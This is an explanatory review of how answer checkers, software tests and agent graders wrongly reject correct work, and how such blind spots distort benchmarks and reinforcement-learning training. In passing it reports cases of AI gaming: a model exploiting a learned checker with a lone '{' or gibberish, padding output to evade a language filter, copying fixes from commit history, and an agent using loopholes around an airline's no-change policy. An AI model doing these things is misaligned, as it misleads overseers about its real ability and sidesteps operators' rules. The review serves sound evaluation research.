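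On average, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts. By the end, it had wrongly rejected at least one attempt on 46.7% of the problems for one model and 50.5% for the other. Xu and colleagues suggest that this share grew because the models tried new answer formats. But it is a running total, which can only rise, so it would have grown even if the formats had stayed the same.

These figures may be high because the researchers looked for problems that other models had rarely solved, and a problem can look hard simply because the checker rejects correct answers to it.

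Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a second checker that runs only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer. The researchers trained this 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 159,000 examples to read the question and both answers and reply "True" or "False". It made each training step about 6% longer. A version that wrote out its reasoning first did no better, and training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

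For the next experiment, they trained the same two base models on 5,000 problems known to produce wrong rejections:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HardVerify-Math** | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| **MATH** | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| **AMC** | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
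| **Olympiad** | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| **Average** | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the researchers selected because Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected answers to them. Without it, the average gain is only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. But the comparison may be unfair to TinyV. The researchers used language models to grade HardVerify-Math but used Prime Verifier to grade the other three tests, where a model that had learned to use a wider range of answer formats could have lost points for correct answers.

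### Accuracy by subject

Huang and colleagues measured the false-negative rate directly because they judged both accepted and rejected answers. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four math datasets and used GPT-4o as the reference standard. Two people independently judged 1,000 examples, including some from a fifth dataset on general science, and their verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

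The table shows the sensitivity of three rule-based checkers, which machine-learning researchers call *recall*, on answers from one strong reasoning model:

| Dataset | Verl | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Math** | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| **DeepscaleR** | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| **ORZ-Math** | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| **Skywork-OR1** | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| **WebInstruct-Verified (general science)** | 35% | 58% | 47% |

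The checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of correct math answers, but between 42% and 65% of correct science answers, which are more varied and less structured. The Verl checker mostly compares text and can't interpret LaTeX, which probably explains its lower scores. *Precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 98% in every case, so precision alone would not have revealed how many correct answers the checkers rejected.

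Like Xu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues added a small language model that gave a second opinion on rejected answers. If the rules have sensitivity *s* and the second checker recovers a share *q* of the correct answers they miss, the combined sensitivity is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

On DeepscaleR, *s* was 93.5% and *q* was 50%, which gives 96.8%, the same as the measured result. This model also rechecked wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and about three in ten of the rejected answers it accepted were wrong. Overall precision fell only from 99.5% to 98.6% because the rules had already accepted most of the correct answers.

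In training, this hybrid raised a model's average score on six math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and took 25.7% more time than the rules alone. A hybrid with a different second checker raised the score on a graduate-level science test from 41.4 to 45.0. The gain was larger in science, where the rules missed more correct answers.

A more accurate second checker did not always give better results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small model to judge answers, raising its sensitivity on rejected answers from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training steps, the model being trained began to exploit this checker by answering with a single "{" or long gibberish. The training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell, and the best benchmark score was only 55.6. Another checker, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and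 its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. TinyV also gives direct verdicts, but Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues don't report how often it accepts wrong answers.

### Why rules mostly reject and model judges mostly accept

A rule-based checker accepts an answer only when one of its rules matches the answer to the reference. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it also rejects correct answers written in forms its programmers didn't foresee.

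A language model can recognize answer forms that no rule covers, but it can also accept a wrong answer because the response looks convincing. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models as judges of whole solutions, without reference answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weaker models more often made obvious mistakes, such as contradictions or bad arithmetic, while stronger models tended to build coherent arguments on an early error.

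A judge whose errors are mostly wrong acceptances can still reject more correct answers than a rule-based checker does. In a comparison on 500 math problems that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and also rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Huang and colleagues found something similar when the small model from their first hybrid judged every answer by itself. It accepted only 72% to 78% of correct answers on the math datasets, apparently because it reasoned too much about easy cases.

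Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers, and model-based checkers can reject correct ones. One rule-based checker in Xin's audit allows an error of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models are supposed to work out a general rule, but the checker tests only whether their output labels each example correctly. Models could pass by listing the labels without finding any rule. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores math answers, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a language model.

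### Misses on hard problems

Wrong rejections can also be concentrated on the problems where correct answers are rarest. Gupta and Joshi report from the study by Zhou and colleagues that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the 15 models solved each problem.

These figures describe judges without an answer key, so they don't apply directly to the rule-based checkers in RLVR. Such a judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is judging. On hard problems, it is more likely to get the answer wrong and so reject a correct response that disagrees with it. The researchers used another language model to check for this and found mistakes in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. The judges were GPT-4o and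 older open models. Newer judges may do better on these problems, but the pattern could reappear on problems that are hard for them.

Rule-based checkers also seem to reject more correct answers on difficult material, even though they have the reference answer. The three checkers that Huang and colleagues tested all had their lowest math sensitivity on Skywork-OR1, one of the more challenging datasets. The Hugging Face checker rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which the researchers attribute to complex problems that only those models could solve. This evidence is less direct because the researchers didn't report sensitivity by the difficulty of individual problems.

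More attempts at a problem may do little to offset a checker's errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of attempts by a small model and found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors on attempts at the same problem, so a checker that wrongly scores one attempt is more likely to wrongly score the others. Gupta and Joshi caution that the difficulty of the problem, which all the attempts share, may explain part of this correlation.

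### Rubrics and step-by-step graders

A grader that checks only the final answer can't penalize an unusual method if the model reports the result in a familiar form, but one that assesses the reasoning could. Some training systems use a language model to score a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and others use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Either might mark down a valid proof by an unusual method for leaving out an expected step.

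Little evidence exists on how often answer checkers reject correct answers. The rubric studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly found the opposite error. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of stronger models, one weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly denied 6.8%. For science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. These rates cover all responses together, so the rate of wrong denials could be much higher for unusual but valid reasoning.

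Process reward models, which grade reasoning step by step, might undervalue sound reasoning in an unfamiliar style. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a process reward model and then rephrased its responses. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so the grader was evidently rewarding particular phrasing. A direct test would compare common and uncommon methods of equal validity, which this experiment didn't do.

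## When software tests accept only one way to solve a task

A math checker compares a model's answer with a reference, while a software test runs the model's code and checks its behavior. In principle, any program that behaves correctly should pass, but many tests also depend on how the program is implemented because they were written to confirm one particular change.

### How a past code change becomes a task

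SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is built from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the pull request, or proposed code change, that later resolved it. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the change, and must write a patch without seeing the tests that will be run on it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass with the original change. The others pass both before and after the change, and check whether the patch has broken something else.

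The tests that check a fix usually come from the same pull request as the fix. Their author wrote them to confirm one change and had no reason to allow for other solutions. They could call a new helper function by name or expect the exact wording of a new error message, since both already existed. Such a test works well for the project, but when it is used to grade other solutions, it turns the author's incidental choices into requirements. OpenAI gives this as a reason why tests from pull requests can be too strict.

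The task mentioned earlier, whose tests import a function that the description doesn't name, comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable should hold. For a variable declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the updated test file imports.

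A model could do the same work in a function with another name, or inside an existing function, and produce the right diagram. But Python would then raise an import error while loading the test file, and none of the tests in that file would run.

Tests can also be too strict about a program's behavior. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which a date field crashed when someone submitted a very large year. According to the issue, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

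### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

As early as 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* listed overly specific tests first among SWE-bench's weaknesses. To create a cleaner version, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks and selected 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

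Many strict tests survived the screening. The February 2026 audit described earlier covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. After the engineers' reviews, another team rechecked every problem they had reported. The numbers of tasks below follow from OpenAI's percentages:

| Main fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
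| **Tests enforce one implementation** | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| **Tests check functions the description doesn't mention** | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| **Other faults** | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| **Total** | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

OpenAI's summary says that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject functionally correct submissions. That total covers more than strict tests, since it includes tests for undisclosed requirements and a few other faults. Tests that enforce one implementation appear in 35.5% of the audited tasks.

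Neither percentage applies to the whole benchmark, because tests that reject correct patches make capable models fail and are therefore overrepresented among tasks that a capable model often fails. If the other 362 tasks, which the engineers didn't review, had no faults, the rate for all 500 would be 16.4%, or 9.8% for strict tests. These are minimums. Some of the unreviewed tasks probably have strict tests too, which o3 passed because it happened to make the same choices as the original developer.

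Aggarwal and Hu's results show how much the selection matters. They used two language models to look for strict tests in all 500 tasks. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best publicly submitted systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Its tests also come from past code changes, but its task descriptions list requirements, which often include the names and messages the tests expect.

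The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many had tests that were too weak. One task was to let users register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task had tests that required a wrong answer, so every correct solution would fail. The project's "is not one of" operator had originally worked like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied the tests from before anyone fixed it.

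OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks in July. The best models' scores on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 tasks for two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests before a researcher made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

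These percentages refer to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% from the earlier audit. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

The 30% figure also combines faults that lower scores with faults that raise them. Strict tests, undisclosed requirements and most misleading descriptions make a model look worse than it is, while weak tests make it look better. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. So most of the broken tasks probably lowered scores, but neither review's total of broken tasks shows how many had strict tests.

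### A separate count of strict tests

Aggarwal and Hu's audit, published in November 2026, focuses on strict tests. They had two language models from different companies read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some would fail. They checked the method on 206 tasks that earlier reviews or results had sorted. It flagged 89% of the tasks with known strict tests and 4% of those without. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

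The 23% is a share of tasks, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. A strict test rejects a correct patch only if it makes a different choice from the one the test requires. On average, 31% of the top 30 systems still solved each flagged task, compared with 88% for the other tasks.

To find out whether the flagged tests had rejected correct patches, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen them and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the fix itself. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. But loosening a test will make more patches pass even if the test was fair. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these passing patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

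Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the 61% as an upper limit on the share of wrongly rejected patches. If every patch in that 61% were correct, each of the top 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so this check isn't fully independent of the original flags.

Weak tests are common too. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of runs that had passed coding benchmarks, found that about one in three violated the task's requirements. On the DeepSWE benchmark, 43.5% did. DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests by hand to accept any implementation that works, which should avoid the pylint problem. But when Zhang and colleagues removed one block of code at a time from the original fixes, they found that on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete fix still passed every test.

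Making weak tests stricter can cause them to reject correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review, describes a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch more wrong patches. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests depended on particular behavior of the original fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove them.

### How strict tests reward memory

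Someone who has never seen the original Pylint fix cannot know that the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. A language model might still use that name, because the fixed code is public and may have been in its training data.

OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which Django introduced in version 4.1 but the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the guess that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". The model then worked out that the code came from just before version 4.1, decided to add the parameter, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

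Suppose two models can each write a correct fix for all 100 tasks in a benchmark, but the tests for 15 tasks require a name that isn't in the task description. The first model uses a different name in all 15 and scores 85. The second has memorized the required name for ten of them and scores 95, although it is no better at fixing bugs. Both would score 100 if the tests accepted any working fix.

To see how much models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled one fix, including its line numbers, after receiving only the task's ID. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training and stopped reporting them.

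But a model can pass a strict test without remembering the fix. Aggarwal and Hu point out that it might have guessed the missing detail or inferred it from the surrounding code. Nearly all the top systems passed a few tests that both judges considered too strict, including one that required an exact error message. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply such details from the issue, either alone or with the project's code. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence of memory because the model's reasoning mentions when the parameter appeared.

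Some models could look up the original fix without having memorized it. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history. A copied fix passes even the strictest test because the test was written for exactly that code.

Auditors can also miss a strict test when the model has memorized the solution it accepts. OpenAI's first audit began with tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed any strict test that o3 could pass from memory.

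### Missed successes on websites and computers

AI agents that use websites and other software face similar problems. After an agent clicks through a shopping site or changes a setting, a program typically checks the agent's final answer, the address of the page it reached, or the data it left behind.

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 recorded attempts at tasks from five web benchmarks by agents built on four models. The benchmarks' official checks passed only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. In one case, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the checker accepted only the park's name.

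The errors also distorted comparisons between models. These are the success rates on WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites:

| Model | Experts | Official checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL** | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| **Llama 3.3** | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Experts found that Claude succeeded almost 22 percentage points more often than Qwen, but the official checks showed a gap of only 1.3 points. The checks also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. The ranking would have stayed the same if the checks had missed the same share of every model's successes and made no other errors.

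A newer audit found a lower rate. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in four setups on a smaller, 165-task version of WebArena. The official checker accepted 192 attempts and rejected 468. Human reviewers found that 47 of the rejected attempts had succeeded, a false omission rate of 10%. If all the accepted attempts were real successes, the checker missed 47 of 239 successes, a false-negative rate of 20%. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the lower figure doesn't show that the checkers have improved.

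The missed successes could have misled a developer. When Gan and colleagues raised the agent's action limit from 15 to 25 in one comparison, its official score fell from 49 tasks to 43. After the human corrections, the scores were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the checker.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded runs that had been marked as failures and found that 16 (10.7%) were successes. Most of the recordings came from AgentRewardBench, but the 10.7% is a false omission rate, so it can't be compared directly with the false-negative rate of 44% above.

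Dong and colleagues found missed successes in 5 of 23 failures from WebArena and 8 of 57 from OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers. They found none in 24 failures from WorkArena, which checks records in business software, though with so few cases the true rate could still be around 10%. Another seven failures came from broken tasks, such as a request for a computer's battery level on a test machine with no battery data. These shouldn't count as missed successes, because the agent hadn't done the task.

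### Wrong format or unexpected path

In many of these misses, as in the errors of math checkers, the agent does the work in the expected way but phrases the answer differently. Zhang and colleagues tested the language model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, by giving it a correct paraphrase of the reference answer for each of 500 tasks, and it rejected 47. It also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice, so some of the rejections may have been random.

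Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a larger effect on CORE-Bench, where the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42%. One problem was that the grader rejected 96.12 when it expected 96.124991. After researchers fixed the grading and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Because they changed both, the difference doesn't show how much the faulty grading alone had lowered the score.

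In other cases, the agent completes the task in a valid way that the checker doesn't accept. Dong and colleagues attribute OSWorld's missed successes to checks of the computer's final state that don't cover all valid solutions. A grader that requires a fixed series of actions would be even stricter. Anthropic advises against such graders in most cases, because agents often find valid approaches that the designer didn't anticipate.

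However, checking the final state doesn't always penalize an agent for taking a different path. In τ²-bench, simulated customers ask an agent for help, and the checker often compares the resulting database with a reference. Zhang and colleagues changed the reference solutions for 146 airline and banking tasks in harmless ways, such as adding a step that only read data, and the checker rejected none of these variants. Their wider audit of agent benchmarks found more leniency than strictness. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the suspected faults that survived review made a checker too lenient and 29 made one too strict.

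Some unusual paths may not be valid. In one τ²-bench banking task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity. Zhang and colleagues took a successful conversation and deleted only the step in which the agent logs the verification. The customer still gives her date of birth and address when asked, but the official checker rejects the attempt because the database contains no record of the verification. A bank may need that record for its own purposes, in which case the attempt is incomplete and the rejection is correct, even though it looks like a blind spot.

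An airline task is harder to judge. The airline's policy prohibits changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader expects the agent to refuse such requests. Claude Opus 4.5 found that it could upgrade the customer to a cabin class that allowed changes, or cancel the booking and make a new one. Anthropic's guide describes the solution in a flight-booking case of this kind as better for the user, though it failed the test. But Anthropic calls these methods loopholes in its report on the model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The model stopped using them when the policy explicitly stated that it was meant to prevent changes by any route. Whether the grader missed a success therefore depends on what the airline wanted, and the original policy didn't make that clear.

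## How training moves a learner toward the route that registers

A blind spot in a benchmark gives a model a lower score than it deserves but doesn't change the model. In training, the score also determines which responses become more likely, so a blind spot can make the model stop using a valid method, even one that works better than the alternative.

### An example with two routes

Suppose a learner can do a task by route A, which succeeds 70% of the time, or by route B, which succeeds 90% of the time. The sensor registers every success on route A but only 70% of the successes on route B, and it never accepts a failure. A route's expected reward is its success rate times the sensor's sensitivity on that route:

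| | Success rate | Sensitivity | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Route A** | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| **Route B** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Route B succeeds more often but earns less, so a learner that maximizes reward will drop it. If *q* stands for a route's success rate and *s* for the sensitivity on it, this happens whenever

*s*<sub>B</sub> × *q*<sub>B</sub> < *s*<sub>A</sub> × *q*<sub>A</sub>

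If route A succeeds 70% of the time, route B succeeds 90% of the time, and the sensor detects every success on route A, then route B earns less reward on average when the sensor detects less than about 78% (0.70/0.90) of its successes. This threshold rises as the two success rates get closer. If route A succeeded 88% of the time, a sensor that missed 3% of route B's successes would reverse the ranking.

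A miss rate that is the same on both routes can't reverse which route earns more reward. If the sensor missed 30% of all successes, the expected rewards would be 0.49 and 0.63, so route B would still earn more. A shared miss rate *m* shrinks the gap between the routes from *q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>A</sub> to (1 − *m*)(*q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>A</sub>). For any *m* below 1, the signal is weaker but still favors the same route. The overall miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm. For a learner that uses both routes equally, the sensor in the table misses only 17% of successes, yet it favors the wrong route.

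To see how the learner moves, let *p* be the probability that it takes route B. Its average reward is 0.70 − 0.07*p*. A typical learner adjusts an internal preference for route B in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)

where *R* is a route's expected reward. The last bracket is −0.07, so the preference falls at every value of *p* between 0 and 1, and enough training brings *p* close to 0. With a perfect sensor, the bracket would be +0.20 and the learner would move the other way.

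If the learner starts by using both routes equally, it truly succeeds 80% of the time and receives an average reward of 0.665. Once it uses only route A, it succeeds 70% of the time and receives an average reward of 0.70, because the sensor now registers every success. Average reward has risen by 0.035, while the true success rate has fallen by 10 percentage points.

Repairing the sensor at this point would help only slowly. When route B makes up 1% of attempts, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at the start, so the pull back toward the better route is about 25 times weaker.

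### What happens inside a group of attempts

GRPO computes each attempt's advantage by comparing its score with those of other attempts at the same problem. If the checker accepts *k* of *G* attempts, the advantage is about √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) for each accepted attempt and −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)) for each rejected one.

Take a group of 20 attempts, ten by each route. Seven attempts succeed on route A and nine on route B, but the sensor registers only six of those nine:

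| | Perfect sensor | Sensor with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts accepted** | 16 | 13 |
| **Advantage of an accepted attempt** | +0.50 | +0.73 |
| **Advantage of a rejected attempt** | −2.00 | −1.36 |
| **Average advantage, route A** | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| **Average advantage, route B** | +0.25 | −0.10 |

The three unregistered successes each get −1.36, the same as a failure. In a mixed group like this one, training therefore makes a correct response less likely when the sensor misses it, rather than just giving it no credit.

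A learner learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores 0. If attempts and misses are independent, the probability of such a group is (1 − *sq*)<sup>*G*</sup>. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts. If the checker misses half of its successes, the chance of eight zeros rises to 66%. For a problem the model solves 80% of the time, the same checker would produce eight zeros less than 2% of the time, so misses waste the most training on problems the model is only beginning to solve.

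However, real misses tend to cluster within a group. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* estimates that, with the correlation mentioned earlier, eight attempts are only about as informative as 1.7 independent ones. Checker errors clustered strongly when the answers were intervals or square roots, and hardly at all when the answers differed only in units.

Many groups give no signal even when the sensor misses nothing. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four attempts at grade-school math problems. Every attempt failed in 55% of the groups, and every attempt passed in another 14.5%. Training with groups of four raised the model's score only from 25.5% to an average of 28.4%, whereas groups of eight raised it to 81.7%.

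Nie and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that gives each accepted attempt +1 and each rejected attempt −1, regardless of the rest of the group. With groups of four, accuracy rose to 73.8%. But the rule relies on rejected answers being wrong. If the checker rejected all eight attempts in a group and one was correct, GRPO's rewards would not make that answer more or less likely, while the simpler rule would make it less likely.

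### Training against a checker with a known blind spot

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built blind spots into a checker. They used it to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can always work out the right answer to these problems, so the researchers could track the oracle reward as well as the reward the model received. Each model trained for 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step.

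In one experiment, the checker rejected any correct answer whose text contained the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed equation. The researchers chose this marker because it was the most common piece of formatting in models trained with a perfect checker. In the reverse experiment, the checker rejected correct answers that lacked the marker. For comparison, other checkers rejected correct answers at random. These are the final accuracies on 500 new problems:

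| Correct answers the checker rejected | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| **Those with the marker** | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| **Those without the marker** | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| **A random 20%** | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| **A random 50%** | 84.1% | 80.0% |

When the checker penalized the marker, learning was slower at first. The models stopped using the penalized format, and from then on the checker scored their answers correctly. Their final accuracy was within half a point of what they reached with a perfect checker.

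A more extreme checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English, which at the start was almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo padded its responses with repetitive English words, which made the program classify them as another language. For both models, the share of correct answers rejected fell quickly and accuracy then improved, after a longer delay than with the format rule.

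The accuracy curve can't show that the model has stopped answering in plain English, because the oracle reward counts a correct sum as 1 whether the explanation is in English, Chinese or padded English. From the curve alone, the models would seem to have recovered from a temporary setback. The miss rate doesn't show the change either, because it falls as the penalized behavior disappears. The change doesn't matter to someone who only needs the number, but the Chinese-speaking model is much less useful to an English-speaking student who wants to follow the working, even if it gets just as many sums right.

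Accuracy could recover here because the models had another way to answer that was about as accurate. In the two-route example, the registered route is worse, so switching to it would lower the oracle reward as well. The arithmetic experiments therefore show what happens when switching loses little accuracy. Even then, with the marker penalized, Qwen was 0.4 points behind on a single attempt but 2.2 points behind when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. That could mean the model had fewer ways of solving a problem left to try, though a test of 500 problems is too small to be sure.

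### Random misses and the index J

Much of the case that misses only delay learning comes from studies of random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarize a checker by Youden's index:

*J* = sensitivity − false-positive rate = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a *J* of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often has a negative *J*.

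Let *b* be the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way to answer, Rad and colleagues derive how GRPO changes *b* over time when the learning steps are small:

d*b*/d*t* = −*η* × (*J*/*σ*) × [*b*(1 − *b*)]²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if *J* is above 0 and more common if it is below 0. As long as *J* is positive, the model should eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, only more slowly, a result the researchers call "rate, not fate".

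They tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. It solved 12.8% of the test problems before training, and these are its scores after 1,410 steps:

| Correct programs rejected | Wrong programs accepted | *J* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
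| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* predicted the direction of learning well. The experiment gives less evidence about the final result, because the models with faulty checkers were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

At a *J* of 0.3, misses did less damage than false positives. The formula suggests that this is because a checker that only misses gives few rewards when a model is usually wrong, so *σ* is small and each reward counts for more. At 12.8% accuracy, the push toward correct answers is about 2.3 times as strong with this checker as with one that only gives false positives. Late in training, however, the theory predicts that misses do more damage. The error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*² without misses, but only 1/*t* with them, so cutting the remaining errors to a tenth would take ten times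 as many steps instead of about three times as many.

A blind spot can harm a learner even when *J* is positive. Rad and colleagues assume that every correct answer to a problem has the same chance of rejection. In the two-route example, *J* is 1.0 on route A, 0.7 on route B and 0.83 overall for a learner that uses both equally, yet training lowers the true success rate.

Their analysis also shows that GRPO can narrow a model's behavior even when the checker is perfect. If several correct approaches earn the same reward, the one the model uses most at the start tends to displace the others, because the model samples and reinforces it more often. The disappearance of a valid approach therefore does not prove that a checker has a blind spot. Egashira and colleagues had better evidence, because the format their checker penalized was common after training with a perfect checker.

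Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that learning can withstand a good deal of random error. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than one point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but each setting had only a few runs, so the true losses could be larger. Reversing a group's scores also reverses its advantages. If this happens with probability *e*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*e*) times the correct one, so it still points the right way when *e* is below one half. However, reversing a random 10% of individual attempts did more harm than reversing 10% of whole groups.

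Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, and they state that these experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". With a random miss rate of 20%, a correct approach has about a one in 3,000 chance of going unrewarded five times in a row, whereas an approach in a complete blind spot is never rewarded.

### Delay or lasting loss

Several studies conclude that misses also lower the final result. Gupta and Joshi base this on Xu and colleagues' TinyV experiments, described earlier, in which recovering many of a math checker's misses raised final scores, though mostly on hard-to-check problems.

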